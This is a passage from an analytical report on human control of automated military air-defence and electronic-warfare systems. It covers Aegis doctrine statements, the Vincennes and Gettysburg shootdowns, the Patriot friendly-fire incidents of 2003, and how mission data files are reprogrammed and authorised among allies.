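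### One statement from detection to launch

Suppose that a destroyer is sailing off a hostile coast to its east, and its officers expect missiles that fly just above the waves. They write an invented statement that launches a missile at any track that meets all of these conditions:

- Nobody has identified it as friendly.
- It is within 20 nautical miles.
- It is flying below 500 feet.
- It is flying faster than 450 knots.
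- It is coming from the east, on a heading that will bring it within 2 miles of the ship.

An enemy missile appears over the horizon 15 miles away. At 600 knots it covers ten miles a minute, so it will hit the ship in 90 seconds. The radar needs a few seconds to establish the missile's speed and heading. Meanwhile the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a coded radio challenge, which a friendly aircraft's transponder would answer automatically, and receives no reply. Ten seconds after first detection, the track meets all five conditions, and Aegis calculates an intercept point and launches an interceptor.

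If the ship's own missile is launched automatically and flies at 1,800 knots, it meets the incoming missile about 10 miles out, which leaves the crew a minute for a second shot if the first misses. If an officer first spent a minute checking the track, the missiles would meet only 2.5 miles out, 15 seconds before impact, too late for a second shot.

The same statement would ignore an attack drone flying at 100 knots. To catch drones as well, the officers could lower the speed condition to 90 knots. But a fighter landing on an aircraft carrier flies low at roughly 140 knots, often close to the carrier's escorts. The original speed condition would have protected the fighter even if its transponder had failed, but with the lower one its safety could depend entirely on being identified as friendly.

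### Modes, testing and ways to stop

The defence analyst Paul Scharre visited the Navy's Aegis training centre for his book *Army of None* (2018), which describes four modes. "SM" stands for Standard Missile, the ship's main air defence weapon.

| Mode | What Aegis does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks the object and calculates how to hit it | Directs each engagement |
| Semi-Auto | Carries out part of the engagement | Decides whether to fire |
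| Auto SM | Carries out more of the engagement | Must still act before a missile leaves |
| Auto-Special | Launches at any track that meets an active statement | Watches, and can stop it |

A person has to approve the shot in three of the four modes, including Auto SM, despite its name. In Auto-Special, the person is on the loop, meaning the system can fire without approval while the person supervises and can stop it.

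The captain approves the doctrine statements and decides when the ship may use them. He can delegate authority to the tactical action officer, who runs the fight from the combat information centre, where the crew watches the radar picture. A cautious captain might let that officer use the first three modes but keep Auto-Special for himself. The captain must also follow the rules of engagement and orders from his superiors. If the officer in charge of air defence for the whole group of ships orders weapons hold, the captain can't use a doctrine statement to get around the order.

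Crews write and test a set of statements before they deploy, and store them so they can activate one quickly. Aegis came with its own onboard training system (Young 1992, *Comparison of Combat System Architectures for Future Surface Combatants*), so a crew can practise against simulated tracks without leaving harbour. A good test of the invented statement would include objects that should not draw fire, such as an airliner, a returning fighter, and the same fighter with a dead transponder.

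To stop an engagement before launch, the crew can deactivate the statement or return to a mode that needs approval. Scharre also describes a fire inhibit switch, which physically prevents the weapons from firing, regardless of the computer's commands. In American air defence, "cease fire" stops further launches but lets missiles already in the air continue to their targets, while "hold fire" is an emergency order to stop those missiles too, if the crew can.

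*Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, stresses that Aegis can return quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby. It also explains that automatic modes exist for raids that would overwhelm human operators. These points are in some tension, because the crew is most likely to need Auto-Special when it has the least attention to spare for noticing a mistake. In the example above, the crew would have only 20 seconds to correct a mistaken launch.

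Activating a stored statement is choosing an approved mode. Changing 450 knots to 90 is adjusting a value, and the new value is within an approved range only if somebody has tested it. A new statement is harder to classify. It resembles a change to control logic because it is a rule that turns a track into an action, but the officers can use only the conditions and actions that the designers built in, and they cannot alter the software that compares tracks with those conditions. Writing a new statement is therefore closer to filling in a form than to rewriting code, though the statement can still combine conditions and actions in a way that nobody has tried.

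### Changes during the Red Sea fighting

In October 2023 the Houthis, who control much of Yemen, began attacking ships in the Red Sea with drones and missiles, and the Navy had to adapt Aegis while crews were using it.

The quickest changes were to radar settings and tactics. Navy Times' *US Navy updating tactics for sensors, weapons based on Houthi attacks* (2024) reports that ships sent recordings of their engagements to the Naval Surface and Mine Warfighting Development Center, whose specialists suggested how to tune the radars. In the six to nine hours before the destroyer Stockdale went into danger, its crew used analysis from ashore at least three times to adjust the radar and their tactics, according to Vice Admiral Brad Cooper in Defense One's *Shore-based analysts help US warships fine-tune for imminent Red Sea combat* (2025).

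This speed was new. Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, quoted by the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, recalled that retrieving and analysing the data from the first engagement took about 40 days. By January 2025 it took 48 hours, plus a few more for final checks. Another officer put the figures at 55 days and 72 hours in the Australian Naval Institute's *Red Sea experience is changing warfare education*. The improvement came largely from sending data over networks instead of shipping tapes around the world. Defense Daily's *Red Sea Analysis Loop Proves Importance Of Navy Updates Via Over-The-Air Networks* (2025) reports that the Navy used the loop 55 times in 15 months, or about once every eight days.

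Software fixes took longer, reaching the fleet in two weeks to three months, the program executive for Aegis missile defence said in Aviation Week's *MDA, U.S. Navy Rapidly Updating Aegis Following Middle East Attacks*. Deployed ships got them first. This was still very fast for Aegis, whose regular upgrades come every four years, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing.

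Navy officials have said much more in public about the speed of these fixes than about who approved them, but the division of work is clearer. Specialists ashore advised on radar settings, and crews made the adjustments. For software, a Navy program office worked with the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. A carrier strike group preparing to deploy tested some of the changes before the Navy sent them to ships in the Middle East, according to Navy Times' *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks* (2024). Later, crews in the Red Sea installed small updates themselves over the air, though this did not give them authority over what the updates contained. Lockheed Martin (2025) presents these installations as an achievement but insists that mission-critical software needs rigorous testing and certification before anyone deploys it.

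These figures are a useful check on the Australian proposal to field tested updates within 24 to 72 hours. The US Navy had a permanent centre of specialists, the manufacturer's engineers and the urgency of a war. It got the data ashore and analysed in 48 hours, but its fastest software fix in Aviation Week's account took two weeks. Over-the-air delivery may have shortened that since, but it cannot speed up the writing and testing, which probably took most of the two weeks.

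### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after first hearing of a possible threat. Two missiles destroyed the aircraft and killed all 290 people on board.

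Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, compared the crew's accounts with the data Aegis had recorded. The data showed an aircraft climbing steadily along a civilian air route and transmitting a civilian code. Men in the combat information centre had told the captain that it was descending towards them and gaining speed. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. He thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led the crew to misread the data.

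One setting did contribute. The crew reported a military transponder code, which helped convince them that they faced a fighter. The probable explanation is that an operator had set his equipment to challenge aircraft at the range of the airport and had not adjusted it as the airliner flew away, so he received the reply of a military aircraft on the ground. The setting affected what he learned about the track but did not control automatic fire.

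The U.S. Naval Institute's *Friend or Foe* (1989) explains that the crew also worked under a convention under which an aircraft had to prove it was friendly, and one that failed would almost certainly be classed as hostile and attacked. An airliner cannot send the military code that identifies a friendly aircraft.

CNAS attributes the disaster to the overload of the ship's commanders and suggests that better automation for combining data might have prevented it. That is possible, but Aegis already had the correct altitude, and the error arose as the crew relayed information from the screen to the captain. A warning that contradicted their spoken reports could have helped more than another source of data. The invented statement above would not have triggered automatic fire, because the airliner was flying too slowly and more than 10,000 feet too high to meet its conditions, but a statement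 written to stop an attacking fighter might have.

### The Gettysburg, 2024

The cruiser Gettysburg ran air defence for the carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. On the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, the Houthis answered American air strikes with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. The Gettysburg then fired at two of the Truman's F/A-18 fighters as they returned to land on the carrier. The crew of the first ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target.

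The Navy's investigators treated the launches as the captain's decision. In passages published in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, they call it "wrong" given all the information available to him, and find that he had lost track of the situation and his team could not help him regain his understanding of it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three contributing causes: too little training together, poor cohesion in the strike group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means that subordinates keep speaking up when they think a superior is wrong. The Gettysburg had worked with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shooting.

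The equipment was in poor condition too. IFF and Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions and identities, had both failed intermittently for weeks. The people on watch did not know that IFF was malfunctioning. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that they had tagged both jets as "unknown" and believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The crew had also reduced the radar's coverage so that the ship's helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shooting. This routine change left them less time to work out what the radar was detecting.

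Some of the trouble came from software. Navy officials told The War Zone that the IFF fault affected ships across the fleet, and that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. Kevin Eyer, a retired officer who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more detailed account before the investigation came out, in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He writes that Aegis automatically challenges a target before any launch and will not fire if the target returns the encrypted friendly reply. He alleges that the ship's software sometimes failed to pass on these replies, and that nobody had told the crew about this known fault. If he is right, the safeguard in the control logic failed because the reply never reached it, which would explain how the ship was able to fire. The investigators still held that the captain had enough other information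 to decide against firing.

Supervision from above also failed. The strike group's commander and his battle watch captain could cancel any engagement the Gettysburg began. At 11:25 p.m. GMT the group's military lawyer noticed friendly symbols where the cruiser had reported an enemy missile, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times quotes the investigators' finding that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The authority to intervene is of little use if the person holding it needs that long to be sure. Both missiles had left the ship by 11:26, so even a prompt order might have come too late for the first jet.

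Neither inquiry blamed automatic fire or a badly written doctrine statement. The crew of the Vincennes passed over correct data from their own system, while crews of Patriot missile batteries in Iraq in 2003 trusted theirs too much. The two naval cases therefore give no reason to take doctrine statements away from captains, but they show how much a statement depends on the person or system that identifies the track. A captain could reasonably approve the 90-knot version for use only while IFF and Link 16 are working, and require the crew to deactivate it when either fails. The watch on the Gettysburg could not have followed that rule, because they did not know that IFF was failing.

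## Patriot batteries in Iraq in 2003

Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, can fire without a person's approval. A battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. An American pilot fired on another battery after its radar locked on to him.

John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes its two firing modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where misidentification was much less likely than in Patriot's crowded airspace. Patriot's version is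 mostly all-or-nothing, and operators can influence it at only a few points, whereas an Aegis captain can write the conditions for automatic fire. The Army told crews not to use automatic mode when it first fielded Patriot in 1984, but changed its approach after the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles leave too little time for a person to work through each engagement.

In 2003 Patriot's task was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general air defence role, although a battery could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, reported that over 30 days the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and destroyed at least eight. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period.

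### The Tornado, the F-16 and the F/A-18

The first shooting came before dawn on 23 March, local time, when a Patriot crew in Kuwait fired on a British Tornado descending towards its base, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their display showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF challenge and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and the rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence.

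The summary does not name the firing mode, but it says that the crew launched the missile, which suggests that a person approved the shot. It also lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, meaning that the battery was isolated, not that it fired automatically. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery. Nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's encrypted IFF worked, but the Tornado's had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit.

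Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, injuring nobody. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, reports that pilots had come to fear flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often. A wrong classification can therefore be dangerous even if the battery never fires.

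By then commanders wanted a further check before any launch. According to Hawley, crews left Patriot in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". On 2 April two batteries reported an incoming ballistic missile to their battalion's command centre. The track was false, caused by interference between radars working close together. The tactical director, who was running the fight from the command centre, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes he only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the ballistic missile's expected position, its seeker detected a US Navy F/A-18. The interceptor destroyed the jet and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

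The official account is less detailed. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded operators at both batteries and the command centre mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. According to another news report, *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the command centre had to launch quickly, and soldiers violated standard launch procedures. Central Command's published summary did not explain the misidentification. Hawley doubts the launch crew ever knew they had engaged an aircraft.

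If Hawley is right, the standby rule is the clearest warning in this episode about delegating settings. Commanders had adopted it within days by combining an existing mode with an existing launcher status. But the combination turned the routine order "ready" into an order to fire, and the tactical director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. A rehearsal with a false track could have exposed the problem. Switching to semi-automatic mode would have given commanders their second look more safely, but it would have slowed the response to real ballistic missiles.

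### Whether narrower criteria would have saved the Tornado

Patriot's software recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent. The British board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

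In hindsight the case for this is strong. A press report in the AI Incident Database says that Iraq fired no anti-radiation weapons. If so, Patriot was wrong every time it classified something as an anti-radiation missile during that war.

Suppose that 5% of the 41,000 sorties included a descent near a battery that matched the broad criteria, and that one aircraft in 1,000 had a dead transponder. If the two were independent, the software would have classified about two friendly aircraft as anti-radiation missiles (41,000 × 0.05 × 0.001). Criteria that matched only 0.5% of sorties would have reduced the expected number to 0.2. These rates are invented, but they show why broad criteria were risky with so many friendly aircraft in the air.

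Narrowing the criteria, however, would have moved danger from the airmen to the battery's crew. If Iraq had secretly bought a missile with an unfamiliar flight profile, it might not have met the narrower criteria, and the crew could have died. Before the war, nobody could be certain that Iraq would not fire such a missile.

The crew were in no position to make this choice on the third night of the war, because they had trained on generic threats and could not see the wider air picture. Choosing new limits required knowing which anti-radiation missiles Iraq had, how they flew, and how coalition aircraft would return to base. According to the board, even the people who wrote the return procedures had not properly accounted for the locations of the Patriot batteries. A theatre headquarters with intelligence analysts and Patriot engineers could have brought this information together in the months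 before the invasion.

It would also have needed to test the result against simulated Iraqi missiles and ordinary friendly traffic, including aircraft whose transponders were not working. DOT&E later wrote that evaluating a Patriot battalion requires simulators that connect to the real equipment and present realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. A captain in the desert could not improvise such a test, but she could use limits that others had already tested.

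The designers would have had to make the adjustment possible. *Machine Failing* argues that earlier feedback from soldiers could have alerted the designers to the need for algorithms that users could adapt to the local threat. A headquarters could have changed the limits within an approved range if they had been values in a protected table, but if they were written into the code, changing them would have meant changing the control logic.

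Authority to narrow the criteria before the war would probably have reduced the danger to the Tornado, but it would not have protected the F/A-18, which was shot down because of a false ballistic missile track. There were also simpler remedies. The British board found that if the Patriot crew had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Better communications might have helped the crew identify it as friendly. Mode 1 codes might have helped too, unless a power failure had disabled the whole transponder.

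### Automation bias and the training of crews

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, distinguishes two kinds of error. A person may fail to act because the machine gave no alert, or may act on an alert that is wrong. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado made the second kind of error, although they sent an IFF challenge first.

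In 2004 the general who ran the Army's air defence centre asked for a study of how the shootings had happened. He wanted to know how operators could be vigilant at the right moment in a job he described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people who knew the system, and watched crews train and operate it.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that tests before the war had shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified tracks, but operator training did not include this information. The Army's air defenders had a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Training rewarded crews for completing set drills, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. The Army's own inquiry concluded that Patriot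 was too lethal for crews with such limited training.

For 12 years, Patriot control officers had trained mainly for ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had atrophied, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The British board also criticised the lack of training in recognising false alarms.

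*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) is a version of a paper that Hawley wrote in 1992. Hawley recalls a member of the Army's investigating team telling him that the 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003.

Still, the crews' trust in the system was understandable. If two of 41,000 sorties ended in a mistaken launch, the rate was about 0.005%. An operator could have watched friendly aircraft for months without seeing a serious error, and each day without one would have strengthened his trust. Experience would not have taught him when to doubt the display, so training had to include the errors he would rarely see at work.

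Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much, since they did what the Army had trained them to do. He also argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic. A commander who keeps a human in the loop may therefore gain little protection if the operator approves everything the software recommends.

Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed an engagement on a misidentified track. This may be true of the Tornado, but it is hard to reconcile with Hawley's account of the F/A-18, in which the batteries were in automatic mode and nobody knowingly approved the shot. Hawley had read inquiry documents, so his version probably deserves more weight.

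*Machine Failing* doubts that more experienced operators would have made the shootings much less likely, because they would still have had little time and poor information. It puts more of the blame on how the Army and the manufacturer, Raytheon, developed the software, with soldiers testing it only after major changes had become too expensive. Hawley recalls an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings, but the Army fielded it anyway.

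The article also describes an accident from the 1991 war, when a Scud missile killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A Patriot failed to intercept it because of a timing error that grew the longer the system's computer ran. Specialists already had a software patch but had given it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. The soldiers knew how they used the computer and the engineers knew how that use would affect it, but neither group knew enough about the other's work.

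The two explanations are compatible, and Hawley himself criticises this style of development. Where they differ, the British finding about delay somewhat supports the case for training. A crew that had practised with false alarms might have waited a few more seconds, although waiting would have felt very dangerous with a missile apparently coming at them.

### Patriot and Aegis compared

Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis to show how organisations can encourage or discourage automation bias. The two systems have similar functions, from manual identification to automatic fire. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, while the Navy preferred human decisions, involved several qualified sailors in identifying a track, and warned crews in a 1991 training manual that their IFF equipment might be faulty.

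The Navy's approach is clearly attractive, but it did not prevent the Vincennes disaster, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. A month after they published, the Gettysburg shot down an American fighter. Under the 1991 manual, sailors also had to assume that an aircraft was an enemy if time was short and they could not get the correct IFF reply. Although the Navy had taught its crews to doubt the equipment, in an emergency they were to interpret the lack of a correct reply much as the Patriot crew did with the Tornado.

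The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of training. Patriot crews expected ballistic missiles, while Aegis crews defended ships against many kinds of attack. Aegis also gave its captain more ways to limit automatic fire. Nobody has compared how similar crews with different training respond to the same false track in combat, though researchers could do so in a simulator.

There were too few engagements to support firm conclusions about the rate or causes of friendly fire. Hawley counts two friendly-fire shootings in 11 engagements by US Patriots, or 18%. *Machine Failing* counts three incidents in 12, or 25%, because it includes the F-16. If each of Hawley's 11 engagements carried the same risk, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 2% to 52%. The British board named eight groups of contributory factors for the Tornado alone, and two shootings are too few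 to rank them statistically. The Defense Science Board, whose full report is secret, admitted that investigators often lacked the data to establish the exact causes of failure.

Some factors are clear even without a ranking. The board concluded from how the system operated, without needing a large sample, that an encrypted IFF reply would have prevented the Tornado's engagement. It is much harder to know whether another month of training would have changed the crew's decision.

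### Changes after the shootings

After the loss of the F/A-18, commanders stopped crews from putting their launchers in fully automatic modes and told pilots to use unencrypted IFF, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other*. Hawley writes that the Air Force also took away all of the Patriot units' engagement authority, even for self-defence, and required specific approval for every shot. This protected friendly aircraft, but a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a crew to request approval. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so nobody learned how much the restriction would have weakened the defence against them.

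The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over Patriot, which would require changes to software, displays and training. It also recommended repairs to encrypted IFF, better sharing of data between air defence systems, and safe corridors for returning aircraft. British commanders recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure.

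By 2017, according to Hawley, the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong and had added oversight to the system's engagement decisions. Trainees practised with incidents like those of 2003 and learned to question the system's classifications. But courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. During tests of software upgrades, crews still made similar mistakes, especially when events departed from the script.

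Those upgrades took time. The Army developed one version of the software to correct many of the faults that the war had exposed. DOT&E reports that a user test of the next version began in May 2012 and ended in January 2013, after a second round of regression testing, which checks whether changes have broken anything that used to work. One new value in a classification table would need much less testing than a whole software version, but eight months is still far longer than the 72 hours in the Australian proposal.

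Little is publicly known about which mode Patriot crews now use by default. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Air Force still held engagement authority for every Patriot shot, but the rules may have changed since. The need for trained crews has grown. The Army calls Patriot its "most stressed force element" and plans to add four battalions (Trevithick, *Overstretched U.S. Army Patriot Air Defense Force To Grow By A Quarter*, 2025). In the 2026 war with Iran, coalition forces fired at least 1,700 Patriot missiles in five weeks (FPRI, *Scaling Patriot Production*, 2026). If the Army releases records of those launches, they could provide much better evidence about modes, crews and mistakes than the 11 engagements of 2003.

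## Updating threat data for combat aircraft, and who controls it in an alliance

The British board that investigated the loss of the Tornado wanted Patriot's criteria to match the threat it faced in Iraq. Air forces regularly make this kind of adjustment to combat aircraft. A fighter carries a receiver that picks up radar signals and compares them with a library of known ones, so the pilot can tell an airliner's weather radar from the radar of a missile battery about to fire. The library is part of a mission data file, a loadable file that specialists keep separate from the aircraft's main software. Revising these files is called electronic warfare reprogramming, and the US Air Force has permanent centres for it.

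### From a new signal to a new file

Suppose an enemy missile radar transmits between 9.1 and 9.3 gigahertz, in pulses 0.8 microseconds long that come 1,000 microseconds apart, and the aircraft's threat library has an entry for it. The pilot flies near a missile battery, and his display shows an unknown signal with the same pulses at 9.45 gigahertz. His jammer depends on the same library, which has no entry for this signal, so the jammer does nothing.

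The Department of the Air Force's manual *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2021) divides the response to a change in threats into four stages: detecting the change, working out its impact, reprogramming, and delivering the result.

The electronic warfare officer of the pilot's wing reports the problem to the major command, the headquarters that oversees a large part of the Air Force, such as its fighters. Analysts may already have found the signal, because they run software that flags any intercepted signal outside the known ranges. Intelligence agencies also assess whether 9.45 gigahertz is a genuine mode of the radar, but the reprogramming centre starts work without waiting for their answer.

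Engineers at the centre then work out how the new signal affects the aircraft's equipment. They and the major command may decide to do nothing, change tactics, or change the data, software or hardware. Until a fix is ready, they send the squadrons a warning with advice, such as to stay further away from the battery.

If the answer is new data, an analyst could widen the existing entry to cover 9.1 to 9.5 gigahertz. But if the local fishing boats have navigation radars at 9.41 gigahertz with similar pulses, pilots would then get missile warnings from fishing boats. A separate entry for 9.44 to 9.46 gigahertz would catch the new signal and leave out the boats. This is why the Air Force collects data on American, neutral and commercial transmitters as well as hostile ones. The centre tests the new file in a laboratory and, if necessary, in flight.

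The centre sends the file to the squadrons with a message explaining the consequences of loading it and of not loading it. The operations director of the major command, or the electronic warfare cell of the theatre's air commander, decides whether to approve it. The Department of the Air Force describes this approval as "authorization, not direction, to load software." The unit's commander, advised by an electronic warfare officer, has the final choice of file, although a higher authority can order units to load one. Maintenance crews install it, and the unit reports back within three working days.

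### Published times

The Air Force sorts changes into three priorities.

| Priority | When it applies | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Combat operations | The centre works around the clock and releases the change within 24 hours |
| Urgent | Usually a crisis | The change reaches flying units within 72 hours, unless the command and the centre agree on another deadline |
| Routine | Normal operations and minor errors | The change goes into the next scheduled update, about every 18 months |

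Timing starts only when someone has validated the need for a change, so it excludes the time a pilot takes to notice and report the signal. Staff normally confirm that a new file works with the equipment squadrons use to load and test it, but in an emergency they save time by sending out the file first and checking afterward. The change still needs a laboratory test, though a computer simulation or an engineering analysis can serve as one.

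The Air Force's goals for emergency and urgent changes are 24 and 72 hours, the same times that West and colleagues propose for retrained models. But the Air Force set its goals for an organisation that already has laboratories, databases and practised staff, and it allows more time for complex changes. Its goals are therefore weak support for applying the same timetable to a model.

The Air Force has since tried to speed up these updates. The 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing now runs much of this work, and one of its officers, Aronson (2023), described an evaluation of a faster process called Agile Integrated Reprogramming. Breaking Defense (2023) reported a goal of updating equipment within three hours.

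### What squadrons and aircrew may choose

A pilot who encounters the signal at 9.45 gigahertz can avoid it, change tactics, adjust equipment settings as far as the rules allow, and report it after landing. He can't add it to the library, because the reprogramming centres write and test all mission data unless they delegate the job.

His commander has more choice, because she can pick from the files that the major command has authorised. In an emergency, she also decides whether her aircraft can fly before crews have loaded the change. Maintenance crews need approval from the wing's electronic warfare officer to load anything. Loading an authorised file is like choosing an approved mode, but writing a new entry means replacing data, and the Air Force reserves that for specialists.

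This division answers a question that the Australian proposal left open. If the captain's drones came under the same rules, she could not use a new model without her headquarters' authorisation, but she could refuse an authorised one unless headquarters ordered her to load it.

The specialists that West and colleagues propose would resemble Australia's own unit for threat data, the Joint Electronic Warfare Operational Support Unit. The unit is a closer precedent for updating target libraries than for retraining models.

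### Where data and software stop being separate

Electronic warfare equipment runs on an operational flight program, which contains the instructions for receiving, identifying and jamming signals. Combat commands cannot change this program, and it contains no data about particular threats. The program gets that data from the mission data file, which describes each radar and specifies how to respond to it.

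Because mission data is separate from the flight program, the Department of the Air Force does not count a change to mission data alone as a modification of the aircraft. Nobody has to submit a modification proposal or recertify the aircraft, as they might after a change to the program. A change to the flight program normally needs a formal technical order, and engineers must always test it against the support equipment. If the program's method of identifying signals does not work on a new radar, adding an entry to the mission data will not help, and the program itself has to be changed through this slower process.

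Classifying a change to mission data as administrative can make it sound milder than it is. Mission data can determine whether an aircraft warns the pilot, jams a radar, releases decoys or targets a threat. On the F-35, it also controls how the sensors search. Suppose a receiver checks 20 frequency bands for 50 milliseconds each, so it returns to every band once a second. If a new file doubles the time for two bands, a full cycle takes 1.1 seconds, and the receiver checks the other 18 bands less often. Engineers can at least calculate this side effect before the aircraft flies.

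The Air Force also has a category called missionware, which combines software applications with data for a particular mission or series of missions. Missionware has properties of both mission data and flight programs, so an officer who approves it cannot assume that only the data has changed. For an autonomous drone, the equivalent might be a package with a new target list and a small program for ranking the targets. That program should be tested like any other new program, even if the package is called "data".

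Equipment that reprogrammed itself in flight would remove the separation, and a commander could no longer read an explanation of a change before accepting it. The technology is attractive because an enemy with a software-defined radar can change its signal faster than a laboratory can send out a file. In 2023 Colonel Josh Koslov, then commander of the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, told Breaking Defense that such technology was "pretty far away" and that people would have to stay involved until it arrived.

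### The F-35 and its partners

The F-35 depends on its mission data more than older fighters do. The data files help it combine detections from several sensors and identify what they represent. According to DOT&E, the US laboratory at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida makes one set of files for operational testing and training, and another for each major region where the aircraft might fight. An F-35 sent from Europe to the Pacific therefore needs the set for the Pacific.

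Australia and Britain opened their own F-35 laboratory at Eglin in February 2020. It compiles information about an area and the forces in it, and crews load the resulting file from a portable hard drive before a flight, as Australia's defence minister explained in The Diplomat's *Australia and UK Open F-35 Reprogramming Laboratory in US* (2020). The building is next door to the American laboratory, according to AviationPros' *United Kingdom, Australia Open F-35 Lab at Eglin AFB* (2020). The laboratory also carried Canada's name, although Canada had backed away from buying the aircraft.

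Canada later returned to the laboratory, where its first two officers raised their flag in October 2024, and it planned to expand to more than 20 people (King, *Canada raises flag joining international reprogramming lab team*). By then the British and Australians had turned the laboratory into No. 80 Squadron (King, *RAF, RAAF reactivate squadron for F-35 reprogramming mission*). The squadron's commander said that success "isn't possible without the unwavering support of the U.S."

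Janes reports that the laboratory lets the three countries quickly reprogramme mission data for "sovereign missions", which a country undertakes on its own authority. They can develop and check their own files there without asking the American laboratory to write them. This matters because allies may expect to meet different radars or want their aircraft to react differently to the same one. A neutral country's radar might be a threat in one ally's war plan and irrelevant to another's.

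The partners' control is limited, however, because they write data for an aircraft whose main software comes from Lockheed Martin and the American-led programme office. The 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing's *350th Spectrum Warfare Group* lists No. 80 Squadron, along with a laboratory for Norway and Italy, under the wing's F-35 Partner Support Complex. Improvements also go through an American contract. Shephard Media's *Lockheed Martin to add new F-35 Mission Data Load production line* describes it as worth up to $213.3 million and including a new production and test line for Australian and British files, due by July 2027.

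If Washington withdrew its support, the partners' aircraft could presumably still fly with their existing files. But those files would grow out of date as enemies changed their radars, and the partners would need another laboratory, with its own tools and intelligence, to produce new files. In return for this dependence, they get specialists and test equipment that few countries could afford alone. The arrangement works well for allies who expect to fight alongside the United States, but less well for a mission that Washington opposes.

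Countries that buy electronic warfare equipment through American government sales can have still less control. The Department of the Air Force defines mission data as something that the force using it can change, but makes an exception for these customers. If the US government allows a country to reprogramme the equipment at home, the country can receive a version of the American threat database cleared for it. Otherwise the database goes only to American facilities, which produce the country's mission data. The Air Force's preferred standard is an initial database and two more at 24-month intervals, although it also has procedures for sending customers emergency changes.

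Forces under a national caveat can at least read the order that restricts them. A supplier that leaves a radar out of an ally's threat database may also restrict that ally's forces, but their pilots may discover the omission only when they encounter the radar.

### Delays at the laboratories

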